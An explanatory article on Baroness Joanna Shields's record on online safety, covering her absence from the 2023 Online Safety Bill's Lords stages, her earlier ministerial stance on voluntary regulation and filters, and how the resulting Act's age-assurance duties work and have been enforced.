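# Joanna Shields and the Online Safety Bill in the House of Lords

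## What the record shows for 2022–23

Joanna Shields, Baroness Shields, is a Conservative member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. She was Minister for Internet Safety and Security from 2015 to 2017. She did not speak on the Online Safety Bill, a government bill that went through the Lords between January and September 2023 and became the Online Safety Act 2023. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, lists no speeches by her between those of 21 May 2020 and 25 July 2024.

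The gap covers the bill's whole history, including the period before it reached the Lords. The Government published a first draft in May 2021 and introduced the bill in the Commons in March 2022. The speeches on either side of the gap are about other subjects, artificial intelligence and Covid-19 in 2020 and democratic values in 2024. The listing should include a speech made at any stage of the bill in the Lords. It covers speeches in the Lords Chamber, and although some bills have their committee stage in a side room, a committee of the whole House considered this one in the Chamber.

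Shields is a technology executive and a life peer, so her seat in the Lords will not pass to an heir. TheyWorkForYou's *Baroness Shields* dates her arrival in the House to 16 October 2014. UK Parliament's *Baroness Shields* lists two unpaid junior ministerial posts, both titled Internet Safety and Security. She held one at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport from 13 May 2015 to 21 December 2016 and the other at the Home Office from 3 December 2015 to 15 June 2017. In November 2017 she told the Lords that she was the Prime Minister's special representative on internet safety. By May 2020 she was chief executive of BenevolentAI, a British AI drug discovery company, and she still held that post while the bill was in the Lords. Consolidate's *Baroness Shields*, a copy of her entry in the Lords register of interests, gives 21 September 2023 as the date the post ended. The same entry lists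 her as founder and management board member of the WeProtect Global Alliance, which brings together governments, companies and charities to fight online child sexual abuse.

Shields is still a member of the House. UK Parliament lists 485 votes by her, the latest on 7 September 2026, and Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Shields Alert Sample* (2026) shows that she spoke again on 21 May 2026.

### The bill's passage and what it became

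Tech Policy Press' *UK Online Safety Bill Enters Final Stages* traces the bill to a strategy paper from 2017, the year Shields left ministerial office, and a white paper (a government statement of planned legislation) from 2019. The bill more than doubled in length, to around 300 pages. It started in the Commons and reached the Lords on 18 January 2023.

UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill completes passage through parliament* (2023) gives the dates of the bill's stages in the Lords. More than 60 members took part in second reading, a general debate on the main issues, on 1 February. Committee stage, the first chance to go through the bill line by line, took ten days between 19 April and 22 June. Report stage, where members can press further amendments, took place on 6, 10, 12, 17 and 19 July. Third reading, for tidying up the bill, was on 6 September. The Commons then rejected or reworked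 some of the Lords' changes, and on 19 September the Lords accepted the Commons' reasons without a vote. The bill received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal agreement that makes a bill law, on 26 October.

On several of those days, peers discussed matters close to her old ministerial brief. Age verification came up at second reading, in committee on 2 May and on the first day of report.

The Act applies to search engines and to user-to-user services, where people can come across what other users post. It also covers sites that publish pornography themselves. Providers must assess the risk that people will meet illegal content on their service and take steps to reduce it, and services that children are likely to use have further duties to protect them. People often call these safety duties a duty of care. Services that allow pornography must verify or estimate users' ages. Mishcon de Reya's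 *The Online Safety Bill* (2023), a law firm's summary from the week report stage ended, describes a "high bar" for how well these checks must work. Some duties, such as summarising risk assessments in the terms of service, apply only to what the Act calls Category 1 services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

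### The four divisions

A division is a recorded vote, in which members vote Content (for) or Not Content (against). No Opposition amendments passed at committee stage, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *House of Commons overview of Online Safety Bill*. The four divisions all came at report stage, and the Government lost three of them.

| Date (2023) | Amendment and mover | Subject | Content | Not Content | Result |
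|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | 35, Baroness Kidron | Harm to children from the design of services | 240 | 168 | Agreed |
| 12 July | 180, Baroness Merron | Review of offences on animal torture content | 211 | 171 | Agreed |
| 19 July | 245, Baroness Morgan of Cotes | Sorting services into categories by size or functionality | 196 | 183 | Agreed |
| 19 July | 258ZA, Lord Allan of Hallam | Information Commissioner's review of technology notices | 70 | 178 | Rejected |

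Shields does not appear in any of the four voting lists. UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023) names all 408 members who voted on 10 July. UK Parliament's other lists name the 382 who voted on 12 July, and the 379 and 248 who voted in the first and second votes on 19 July.

Her absence is not evidence of what she thought of the amendments. According to UK Parliament's page on her votes, members may miss a division because they are on other parliamentary business, cannot attend, or are in the House but choose not to vote. Because "there is no procedure for recording intentional abstentions", the lists do not distinguish members who abstained deliberately from those who were away. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher (a member with no party whip) who campaigns for children's safety online, moved amendment 35 and won it. She is in neither list for 19 July, but nobody would take that as indifference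 to the bill. Party turnout can also change sharply within a day. On 19 July, 104 Labour members voted in the first division and six in the second.

Her party's votes don't establish her position either. The bill was a Conservative government's, and Conservatives who voted mostly backed the Government. None voted Content on amendments 180 and 258ZA, but five did on amendment 35 and three on amendment 245. Baroness Morgan of Cotes, a former Culture Secretary, and Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a former chief executive of the telecoms company TalkTalk, voted against the Government on amendments 35 and 245 and with it on amendment 180. A Conservative with a background in technology or government could therefore have voted either way.

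### Amendments 180 and 245

Amendments 35 and 258ZA relate directly to positions Shields took as a minister on platforms' duties and encryption. The other two are less closely related to anything she dealt with, but they changed the Act.

Baroness Merron, a Labour peer, proposed Amendment 180 to address videos and other posts that show or encourage the torture of animals. It required the Secretary of State to review whether existing criminal offences covered such posts and, if they did, to add those offences to Schedule 7 of the bill. That schedule lists priority offences, the crimes that services must work hardest to keep off their platforms.

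The Government responded with a quicker alternative. In the Commons debate of 12 September, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), the minister praised Merron for championing the cause and presented the Government's own changes as a way to speed things up. Two days later, the House of Lords' *Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Amendments and Reasons* (2023) listed a motion from the Lords minister, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, asking members to drop what appears to be her amendment and accept a Commons text in its place. Schedule 7 of the Act as passed lists the offence of causing unnecessary suffering to an animal, from the Animal Welfare Act 2006, so the review is not needed and Merron got most of what she wanted, though not in her wording.

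Amendment 245, moved by Baroness Morgan of Cotes, changed one word in Schedule 11. That schedule governs how services enter the categories that carry extra duties. The bill had tied this to a platform's size *and* its functionality, meaning what it lets users do, so a small site could stay out of the top category however risky its features were. The amendment replaced "and" with "or", so that either could be enough. According to UK Parliament's account of the debate, the purpose was to give Ofcom more flexibility in deciding where a platform belongs. The change makes it possible for a small site to be in the top category, but does not put any particular one there.

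This was the closest of the four votes, with a margin of 13, and the amendment seems to have survived better than Merron's. One of the motions of 14 September concerns a Lords amendment to Schedule 11, which, judging by its position, is almost certainly this one. In that motion, Lord Parkinson asked the House to agree to two Commons changes rather than give up the amendment.

Amendment numbers restart at each stage, so the same number can refer to different proposals. Amendment 35 at report was Kidron's, but amendment 35 in committee was a proposal by Baroness Morgan of Cotes that safety features should be on their safest settings by default. Once the bill went back to the Commons, Kidron's amendment became Lords amendment 17 in UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved*.

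### Signatures, written questions and mentions

A member who neither speaks nor votes on a bill can still appear in its record by putting her name to an amendment. Those names are in the marshalled lists, the official lists of amendments in the order the House will take them. UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* has ten marshalled lists for committee, five for report (the first also has a revised version) and one for third reading, along with supplementary sheets.

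Shields's name is not on amendments 1 to 33 in the first committee list, UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments* of 17 April 2023, or on amendments 13 to 43 in the third, UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* of 25 April. These amendments are a small sample, since they go no further than clause 12 of a bill with 212 clauses and include nothing from report or third reading.

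Amendments also gain signatures from one list to the next. Amendment 14, on protecting end-to-end encryption, had two signatures on 17 April and three by 25 April, after Baroness Fox of Buckley added her name. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle signed Amendment 25, on children's rights, over the same eight days. A peer missing from an early list may well appear in a later one, so it is unclear whether Shields signed an amendment to this bill. The listing of her speeches shows that she moved none, because a member must speak to move an amendment, but she could have tabled one or added her name in support without speaking.

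Shields may also have sent ministers written questions, which a listing of speeches in the Chamber would not include. Searches of the 2023 debates turn up no other peers who mentioned her by name. This is weaker evidence than the absence of speeches in her own listing, since a search for her name would miss a passing reference to "the former minister".

### The other Online Safety Bill

Someone might remember Shields speaking on the Online Safety Bill because she spoke on an earlier bill of the same name. Baroness Howe of Idlicote introduced an Online Safety Bill [HL] in 2015 ("[HL]" marks a bill that started in the Lords). It was a private member's bill, meaning that it came from an individual member and not from the Government. It dealt with internet filters and age verification, and was much narrower than the 2023 bill. Shields responded from the front bench as the responsible minister,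 giving the Government's position at the time, more than seven years before the 2023 bill reached the Lords.

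## Voluntary action or legal duties for platforms

When Shields answered the Howe bill, she defended self-regulation, in which companies agree with government to protect users but no law requires them to. By 2017 some peers were asking her for statutory guidance instead. Ministers issue such guidance under an Act of Parliament, which determines whether people must take it into account or are free to ignore it. The Online Safety Act 2023 went further and put legal safety duties on the companies.

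Suppose a video platform's algorithm recommends posts encouraging self-harm to a 13-year-old. Under self-regulation, the platform may have its own rule against such posts, and a minister can complain, but the company breaks no law by doing nothing. Statutory guidance would describe what the company ought to do, and critics could hold it to that, but nobody could fine it for falling short unless the Act behind the guidance provided for penalties. Under section 12 of the Online Safety Act, the platform must use proportionate systems designed to prevent children from coming across content that encourages self-harm. It must also assess that risk in advance, taking its own algorithms into account, and Ofcom can fine it for failing in either duty. A single bad recommendation does not necessarily break the law, because the duty concerns the platform's systems rather than each post.

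### Filters in most homes

In 2015 Shields defended a voluntary scheme for home internet filters. Two years earlier the Government had agreed with the four largest internet providers, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, that they would make customers choose whether to switch on a filter for adult content. The Howe bill would have made filtering a legal requirement for every internet provider and mobile operator. At second reading on 17 July 2015, reported in Hansard's *Online Safety Bill [HL]* (2015), Shields told peers that more than 90% of consumers were already offered a filter. Mobile operators switched theirs on by default. In committee on 11 December she said, "We do not need to legislate here."

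Peers replied that children also lived in the remaining homes. In the committee debate (Parallel Parliament, 2015), Lord Morrow, a Democratic Unionist, cited Ofcom figures putting the big four's market share at 88%. A survey of 14 smaller providers had found only four with filtering nearly comparable to the big four's, while seven could give no information about filters. Shields had said in July that providers without filters made this clear to customers when they signed up, but Morrow pointed out that only one provider in the survey had stated it plainly.

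The 90% figure also measured how many were offered filters rather than how many used them. In a debate on 1 December 2016, included in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2017), Shields herself reported Ofcom research showing that two-thirds of parents knew about filters and roughly a third used them. That level of use is a much weaker basis for leaving the law unchanged than the 90% figure.

Even when switched on, a filter would do little to protect the 13-year-old on the video platform. The Earl of Erroll, a crossbencher who chaired an industry group working on age checks, explained at second reading that an internet provider can block a whole site but cannot pick out unsuitable material within it. A parent could block or allow the platform but could not control the feed. The Act puts the duty on the platform, which controls the feed, whether or not the company has agreed to act.

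Meanwhile, the voluntary scheme itself seemed to need legislation. New EU rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, appeared to threaten the filters, and the Prime Minister had promised legislation to protect them. Shields therefore told the committee both that filters needed no statute and that the Government must legislate by December 2016 to keep them legal. The Bishop of Bristol was "not quite sure how that squares up". The two positions are compatible if the law permits filters without requiring them, which is the approach the Government eventually took. In December 2016 Shields said that, according to the Government's latest legal advice, filters that customers could turn off already complied with the EU rules. The Government would still amend its Digital Economy Bill to state that providers "may offer" them.

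### Technology moving faster than law

Her second argument to the committee was that by the time a law took effect, "the world will have moved on". She preferred to work through the UK Council for Child Internet Safety, a forum of government, companies and charities that could change its advice as products changed.

She gave her best example a year later to the Lords Select Committee on Communications, and *Children and the internet* (2016) records the hearing. Officials had shown Google and Microsoft that auto-complete in their search engines was helping people find images of child sexual abuse. The companies changed it, then studied people's search terms and adjusted their technology to break the links to such material. Google reported an eightfold fall in searches for it. Shields argued that Parliament could never have legislated for such a good fix, because each company had built one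 to suit its own product. She called regulation "the ultimate hammer", available if persuasion failed.

This is good evidence that companies can act quickly, but it comes from an unusually easy case. Child abuse images are illegal wherever these companies operate, and removing them loses the companies little revenue. Shields told the same hearing that the record on violent and abusive content was "spotty". Changing a recommendation system that keeps children watching is harder still, since the company earns money from it.

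Peers had already answered the argument about speed in 2015. The Howe bill allowed ministers to extend its duties to new kinds of provider. Baroness Howe said this was needed because Ofcom's 2010 report on children's media use had not mentioned tablets, and five years later more than half of three- and four-year-olds used one. Lord Harris of Haringey, a Labour peer, accepted that engineers would need time to build new systems, but said they would need the same time under a voluntary scheme. He argued that a law would make the timetable firmer and leave less room for delay. Howe also gave examples of voluntary codes failing. It emerged in 2010 that BlackBerry had ignored the mobile operators' code on adult content, and by 2013 Tesco Mobile had done the same, though both later complied.

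Shields had some support from Erroll, who warned peers against legislating in haste, citing earlier measures against illegal downloading that had passed quickly and then proved unworkable. He wanted a law eventually, but a more carefully drafted one aimed at websites.

The Act deals with the problem by setting broad duties and leaving the detail to codes of practice, which Ofcom writes, must keep under review and can revise. A company that follows the relevant code counts as meeting its duty. It may instead use other measures that achieve the same result, which leaves room for fixes of the kind Google and Microsoft built. The codes can still fall behind, because Ofcom has to consult on substantial changes and put them before Parliament.

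### Platforms based overseas

On 15 March 2017 Baroness Nye, a Labour peer, asked Shields whether the Government planned statutory guidance to make social media sites deal with online abuse. The BBC had just reported 100 images of children to Facebook, which removed 18 of them. Facebook asked the BBC for copies of the images, then reported the journalists to the police when the BBC sent them.

Shields replied that legislation alone would not be enough, because most platforms were based overseas and it was hard to design rules that would reach them and stay current. Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat, said Facebook was plainly not following the existing guidance and asked when it would become statutory. Lord Cashman, for Labour, wanted statutory guidance but accepted that it was not the whole answer. Shields maintained that companies complied with the existing guidance, but the BBC's experience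 makes that hard to accept, at least for Facebook.

The difficulty with foreign companies was real, but Howe had proposed a solution in 2015. Her bill borrowed from a 2014 gambling law that requires foreign betting sites to hold a British licence and lets payment companies cut off those without one. By March 2017 the Government was using a similar method itself. Shields had told the Lords in December 2016 that the Digital Economy Bill would let a regulator act against pornographic sites without age checks by notifying their payment providers and, as a last resort, having internet providers block them. Her objection was therefore weaker than it had been two years earlier.

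The Online Safety Act applies to a service with links to the UK, wherever its owner is based. A service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users, targets the UK market, or can be used in the UK and has content that poses a material risk of significant harm to people there. If a company will not comply, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms or advertisers to stop doing business with it, or internet providers to restrict access to it. Collecting fines abroad is harder. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025, and 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay.

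### How her position changed

Shields was giving the Government's case as a minister, so her arguments of 2015–17 do not establish what she thought privately. In December 2015 she said she saw no reason to expect the voluntary approach to stop working. By March 2017 she no longer treated a legal obligation as unnecessary. She called statutory guidance "one of a range of options" for placing an obligation on companies, but did not promise it. The Digital Economy Act, passed the following month, required ministers to publish a code of practice for social media companies on bullying and similar conduct, but the companies had no legal duty to follow it.

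She left office that June and spoke twice from the back benches in November, though as the Prime Minister's special representative she was still not wholly independent of the Government. In *A Manifesto to Strengthen Families* on 2 November, Shields (2017) spoke mostly about parents. She cited a survey of 2,000 secondary school pupils in which 44% felt upset or ignored because their parents overused their phones, and she linked social media to the rise in self-harm among girls. She asked policymakers to treat dependence on technology as an urgent problem for families, but she did not ask for a law or any particular step by companies.

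In her speech five days later, on a Lords committee report about children and the internet, Shields asked for both voluntary action and legal duties. According to UK Parliament's record, she cited the committee's finding that "self-regulation by industry is failing" without disputing it, and endorsed its call for minimum standards of child-friendly design. This was a marked change from her position as a minister, when she had called the British approach the envy of other countries. The law she asked for was narrow, however. She wanted the Data Protection Bill, then before Parliament, to adopt at least the stronger rights in the EU's new data protection regulation. For other harms, she wanted faster government action and "a coalition of the willing", and did not propose a regulator with powers to fine.

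By 2022 Shields was calling for regulation in general terms. *Protecting tomorrow's children in the AI digital revolution* looked back on a WeProtect summit held in Brussels that June, while the Online Safety Bill was in the Commons. Virtual spaces had developed without the regulation children needed, she wrote, and new technologies would repeat the harm if companies released them in the same way. She still expected companies to act responsibly. She also named the Online Safety Bill, praised the UK Government for it, and hoped that the "stringency" of this and similar European measures would set an example to the world.

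The essay is the closest she came to stating support for the bill while it was before Parliament. She wrote it seven months before the bill reached the Lords and did not comment on any clause, so it cannot show how she would have voted on later amendments. In it, she no longer treated the pace of technology as a reason to avoid legislation. She wanted regulation that could adapt to new threats, much as Howe and Harris had in 2015.

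### Amendment 35 and harm from design

Much of the argument over the bill in the Lords was about what counts as a source of harm. Harm can come from content, such as a post encouraging self-harm, or from a design feature such as autoplay, which starts the next video before a child has decided to watch it. Autoplay might keep a child awake late into the night even if each video is harmless.

The bill already required services to assess the risk of children coming across several kinds of harmful content. Amendment 35 added to that list "features, functionalities or behaviours" that are harmful to children, including those that a service's design creates. UK Parliament's text of the amendment carries the names of Baroness Kidron, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, Baroness Harding of Winscombe and the Bishop of Oxford. In their explanatory note, they described harm from design as separate from, and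 additional to, harm from content. In the debate, Kidron (2023) also read out a related amendment, 281F, which covered the cumulative effect of several harms on a child.

The minister, Lord Parkinson, thought the change unnecessary and possibly damaging. He told peers that the bill's objectives already covered algorithms and functionalities, and that the amendments could "weaken" it. Research Live's *Peers want curbs on social media algorithms* quotes Kidron's reply that she could not accept "that all harm comes from content", and that it would be foolish to exclude other sources with AI and immersive technology on the way. LBC reports Baroness Benjamin's view that the point was to make companies responsible for the design of their products. The Lords agreed to the amendment. When the Government returned to the subject later in report stage, the minister insisted that this was "not just a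 content Bill", as recorded in the debate on Parallel Parliament.

The Commons did not keep Kidron's wording, but the Act goes some way towards it. Section 11 requires a children's risk assessment to consider features that affect how much children use a service (the Act's example is autoplay) and the effect of that use on the risk of harm. It also requires companies to consider how their design and business model raise or lower the risks. Section 1 states that the duties seek to make services "safe by design". Kidron wanted features listed separately, alongside the kinds of harmful content, but the Act does not do this. A company can therefore more easily argue that a compulsive feature matters only when it leads children to harmful material.

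Shields had used the same phrase in her first speech in the House, on 20 November 2014. In *UN Convention on the Rights of the Child*, Shields (2014) urged companies to put safety first in every part of a product's design, so that what they made for children was "safe by design". She also praised Kidron's iRights campaign for young people online. But as minister she relied on a voluntary guide for developers. When Kidron asked at the 2016 hearing whether companies' duty of care should extend to matters such as high privacy settings and location tracking, Shields talked mainly about schools, communities and teaching children to cope online. In November 2017 she told the Lords that the time for talking about safety by design had passed.

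Her later views are closer to the thinking behind amendment 35, although there is no evidence that she backed it. The issue was back in Parliament in spring 2026, when ministers were taking a new power over children's use of online services. Westminster Brief's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* lists addictive features and "stranger pairing" among the ministers' targets, and reports that they tabled an amendment requiring the Secretary of State to have regard to addictive design when deciding how to use the power.

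### AI and children

Shields returned to the Online Safety Act on 25 July 2024, in her first speech in the Lords for four years. *2 Baroness Shields debates involving the Ministry of Defence* (2026) gives the text. She said governments had spent more than a decade seeking voluntary compliance from big technology companies, but "the incentives to co-operate remain misaligned". She also said that measures such as the Online Safety Act responded to harms without addressing their cause, which she identified as business models built on advertising and surveillance. She wanted rules that would give people transparency and choice over algorithms. Her criticism is largely fair, because the Act makes companies consider their business model when they assess risks but does not stop them from making money by holding children's attention.

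Shields applied the same reasoning to AI in an undated essay, *A Decade of Warnings. Now the World Is Finally Listening*. It is almost certainly from November 2025, since it describes a Vatican meeting "this month" that Joanna Shields' *News, Events & Videos* places in that month. The essay described children forming emotional bonds with AI companions that simulate intimacy. She argued that voluntary action could not be the foundation of child protection because "incentives overpower ethics". She considered regulation essential, but thought it could not be the main mechanism either because it moves more slowly than the technology. She had made the same argument in 2015, but now reached a different conclusion. She wanted independent audits with access to companies' data and commercial incentives that reward safety, and she thought some products should not exist at all.

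On 20 February 2026 she spoke about AI systems that talk to children one to one. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Safeguarding Children with Responsible AI* (2026), she argued that rules that apply only after harm has happened do not suit such systems. She called for age-appropriate default settings and guardrails.

The Act covers some of these systems. A chatbot is covered if users can share its output with other users of the same service, as on a social network. One that searches several websites counts as a search service, and one that generates pornography comes under the duties on pornography providers. Ofcom set out this reading in an open letter in November 2024. A companion app in which a child talks only to the software, with no web search and no pornography, can fall outside the Act, though this is the sort of product that worries Shields most.

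In March 2026 the Lords amended the Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers change the Online Safety Act's coverage of AI without another bill. The power places no duty on any chatbot until ministers use it. Shields did not speak on the change. Parallel Parliament's listing, as of April 2026, has no speech by her after July 2024.

Shields spoke about AI and national sovereignty on 21 May 2026, in the foreign affairs and defence debate on the King's Speech, which sets out the Government's plans for new laws. IAPP's *King’s Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted that the plans did not include an AI bill. Shields was concerned that a few unelected people were deciding how AI developed, and that without shared rules a company that held back would lose out to its competitors. She asked the Government to build an international coalition on AI and to put the subject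 at the top of the agenda for the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. She did not discuss children or the Online Safety Act.

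## Age verification and age assurance

Shields generally argued for voluntary action, but on pornography she later explained a compulsory scheme to the Lords. In December 2015 she wanted industry to adopt a common standard for checking users' ages. A year later she described how a regulator would have sites blocked if they did not check ages.

Age verification means checking a user's age against evidence, such as a passport or a bank record. Age assurance also covers age estimation, where software works out a probable age from something like a face. Peers in 2015 talked about verification, but the 2023 Act accepts either verification or estimation.

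### How the checks work

In an identity document check, the user usually photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the date of birth and looks for signs of forgery. The user then takes a selfie, which the software compares with the photo on the document. This makes it harder for a teenager to use a parent's passport. A "liveness" test, such as asking the user to turn their head, guards against someone holding a picture up to the camera. The method gives an exact age, but a good forgery can pass, and adults without photo ID cannot use it. It also poses the greatest privacy risk, because a company handles the person's name, face and document when they are trying to watch pornography. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users. Those users had sent in the photos to appeal against decisions about their age,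 and an outside contractor was handling the appeals.

Bank and mobile checks rely on a company that already holds evidence of the customer's age. In an open banking check, the user logs in to their bank and allows it to confirm that they are over 18. The site receives only a yes or no, not a bank statement. In a mobile check, the phone network confirms whether the adult content filter is off for a particular number. This works because, as Shields told peers in 2015, UK networks ask for proof of age before removing the filter. Both checks fail when a child uses an adult's account or phone, and the mobile check also rejects adults who never had the filter removed. Both reveal less than a passport does, though the bank or network may learn that its customer is trying to pass an age check.

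In facial age estimation, the user looks into a camera and a model trained on faces of known ages estimates their age. The user doesn't have to give a name or show a document, and the company can delete the image immediately, though the user has to trust that it does. The estimate can be wrong by several years, and the errors may be larger for some ethnic groups or for one sex. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that services offered this method more often than any other, with photo ID second.

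### Choosing a cut-off for face estimation

Because the estimates are imprecise, a service that wants to keep out under-18s can set its cut-off above 18, much as British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID. Suppose a system's estimates follow a bell curve around the true age, with a standard deviation of three years, so that about two-thirds of them are within three years of the truth. Suppose it checks 1,000 people aged exactly 17, 1,000 aged 20 and 1,000 aged 30.

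| Cut-off | 17-year-olds admitted | 20-year-olds challenged | 30-year-olds challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 369 | 252 | 0 |
| 21 | 91 | 631 | 1 |
| 25 | 4 | 952 | 48 |

With the cut-off at 18, a 17-year-old gets in whenever an age-estimation system overestimates their age by more than a year, which happens 37% of the time. With the cut-off at 25, the error has to exceed eight years, and almost no 17-year-olds get in. But nearly all 20-year-olds, and about one in twenty 30-year-olds, must prove their age some other way. A higher cut-off therefore protects more children but leads more adults to use documents and bank records, which reveal more about them.

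Allowing users to retry weakens any age cut-off. If the errors on each attempt were independent, a 17-year-old would have a 38% chance of passing the 21 cut-off within five attempts. The real chance would be lower, because the system will probably give similar estimates for the same face.

### The debate of 11 December 2015

Part of the Howe bill would have made foreign pornography sites obtain a licence and check ages. In the committee debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Shields agreed with the aim and said the only disagreement was about how to achieve it. The Conservative manifesto had promised to keep under-18s away from online pornography. Shields said the Government had been taking expert advice and would open a public consultation soon after the new year. When peers proposed an independent body to hear appeals from sites, she called it "a very good suggestion" but premature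 before the consultation.

Shields preferred an industry standard to a statutory rule. The British Standards Institution was working on one with the Digital Policy Alliance, where the Earl of Erroll led work on age checks. Internet providers could adopt it voluntarily, which she thought much better than telling them how to do it. She had a point about the technical detail, which Parliament is badly placed to write. The institution published a standard, PAS 1296, in 2018. But a standard only helps companies that want to check ages, and a pornography site that checks loses visitors to competitors that do not.

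Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, speaking for Labour, found the Government's response "rather confusing". He thought ministers were happy to talk up popular measures but reluctant to enforce them. Later in the debate he said that Shields had denied any reluctance to act but had taken care not to promise a law, while the Prime Minister had promised one. He thought it would be ridiculous to waste the bill before them if the Government was going to legislate anyway.

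Shields replied that peers had confused two separate matters, because the Prime Minister's promise concerned the legality of home internet filters, not age checks on pornography. This explained the dates but did not answer Stevenson's main question. Shields had talked of proceeding "voluntarily" at one point and of "the resulting legislative approach" at another. His complaint was fair, because a peer listening that day could not have known whether age checks would become a legal duty.

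### The Digital Economy Bill and Part 3

On 1 December 2016, after the Government had consulted and decided to legislate, Shields gave the Lords a clear account of how age verification would work. The regulator would be the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), best known for cinema age ratings. It would identify commercial pornography sites that people in the UK could reach and assess whether their age checks were good enough. If a site failed, the BBFC would notify its provider. If the site still did nothing and took payments, the BBFC would tell the payment company, which could then withdraw its service. Finally, the BBFC could require internet providers to block the site, a power the Commons had added that Monday.

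Shields called this a targeted approach that left adults free to watch pornography. She said the industry had assured ministers that it would comply, and she accepted that no solution would be 100% effective.

The plan became Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017. Ministers missed their first target date of April 2018. Parliament approved the BBFC's guidance that December, and the Government set a new date of 15 July 2019. It postponed the scheme again in June 2019 because it had failed to notify the European Commission of the guidance, as EU rules required. On 16 October 2019 the Culture Secretary, Nicky Morgan, announced that Part 3 would not come into force and that the Government would pursue the same aim through its wider plans on online harms, which became the Online Safety Bill. Morgan, by then Baroness Morgan of Cotes, later moved amendment 245 to that bill.

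The missed notification explains a delay of some months, but not the decision to abandon Part 3. Morgan justified that decision by saying a single wider law would be more coherent, and Part 3 did have a large gap. Regulations exempted most free sites where pornography made up less than a third of the content, so a child could still have found pornography on social media. Privacy campaigners had also objected that the certification scheme for age-check companies was voluntary. Still, Part 3 was ready to use, and after the government dropped it, most pornography sites had no duty to check ages until 2025.

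### What the 2023 Act requires

The Act requires two groups of services to use age assurance. Sites that publish pornography themselves have had to do so since January 2025. Since July 2025 the duty has also applied to user-to-user services that children are likely to use, if they allow "primary priority content", the Act's term for pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A platform that bans all of this content is exempt from this duty, though Ofcom's code still recommends age checks if the platform cannot remove the material. Search engines do not have to check ages. The Act as passed in 2023 did not require platforms to set a minimum age, or to use highly effective checks to enforce one they had chosen. But a platform that uses age assurance to keep out users below a certain age must apply that limit consistently.

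The checks must be "highly effective" at correctly determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom's guidance divides this into four criteria:

- **Technical accuracy:** the method gets ages right in tests.
- **Robustness:** it also works in real conditions and against people trying to fool it.
- **Reliability:** it gives consistent results, based on trustworthy evidence.
- **Fairness:** it does not work much worse for some groups than for others.

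Ofcom has set no minimum accuracy figure, so each service chooses its own cut-off and must be able to justify it. The guidance lists seven methods that can qualify: the four described above, credit card checks, digital identity services and estimates based on where someone has used their email address. Asking users to state their own age does not qualify.

The "highly effective" test was added to the bill in the House of Lords. The version passed by the Commons required publishers to ensure that children could not normally encounter their pornography, and mentioned age verification only as an example of how to do this. Lord Bethell, a Conservative, and Baroness Kidron were among those who pressed for a stricter requirement in committee. At report stage the Government proposed its own amendments, which made age verification or age estimation compulsory, set the "highly effective" standard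 and ruled out self-declared age. The House agreed to them without a division, so there are no recorded votes on them by Shields or any other member.

| | Part 3 of the 2017 Act | Online Safety Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Commercial pornography sites | Pornography publishers, and platforms that allow primary priority content and are likely to have child users |
| Standard | Children cannot normally reach the material | The same for publishers, and prevention for platforms, with "highly effective" checks for both |
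| Regulator | BBFC | Ofcom |
| Maximum fine | £250,000 or 5% of turnover, but the BBFC never received the power to impose it | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Payment companies | BBFC notifies them and they choose whether to act | A court can order them to withdraw |
| Blocking | BBFC can require it | A court can order it |

The Online Safety Act covers far more services than the 2016 plan and has much larger fines. The 2016 plan would have made the last stage of enforcement, blocking a site, quicker because the BBFC would not have had to go to court. The Act partly reflects Shields's preference for leaving the technical detail to experts, since it sets the required result and lets companies choose among methods. It also imposes a legal duty, which she resisted in 2015.

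### Results since 2025

Ofcom collected data from 32 pornography, social media and dating services, which completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, compared with 3 million in the previous six months. All of the UK's ten most popular pornography sites now check ages, as do most of the top 100. On average, 58% of users who completed a check were judged to be adults or above the service's higher cut-off. The rest included both children and misjudged adults, in unknown proportions.

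Age checks are much less common on smaller sites. Almost half of the pornography services that children visit have none, and children can find these services through search engines. On social media, some of the platforms most popular with children rely on age inference, which guesses a user's age from their activity. Ofcom does not list age inference among the methods that can be highly effective, and believes some of these systems may have missed large numbers of children. AVN's *Ofcom Releases Annual Report on AV Usage, TikTok Probed* (2026) reports that Ofcom announced an investigation into TikTok when it released these findings.

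Ofcom began enforcement against pornography sites in January 2025 with its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025). That December it fined the adult site provider AVS £1 million, which the law firm Slaughter and May described as the regulator's most significant fine to date. *Ofcom Fines Operator of Fapello.com £630,000 for AV 'Failings'* (McGrady, 2026) reported another fine in July 2026. On 4 September Ofcom (2026) fined a provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and said the site had since introduced age checks. Later that month Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, was meeting its duty to keep children out.

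Estimates of how many children bypass age checks depend on what is counted. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* reports Ofcom survey figures showing that 5% of children said they had bypassed an age check and 16% thought they could. A quarter of those aged 11 to 17 had used a virtual private network (VPN) in the previous six months, which can make a user appear to be in another country, where the site may not check ages. The 5% figure probably understates evasion, since some children will not admit to it, while the VPN figure overstates it because people also use VPNs for other reasons. Sites without checks may be the bigger problem, because children don't need to bypass anything to use them.

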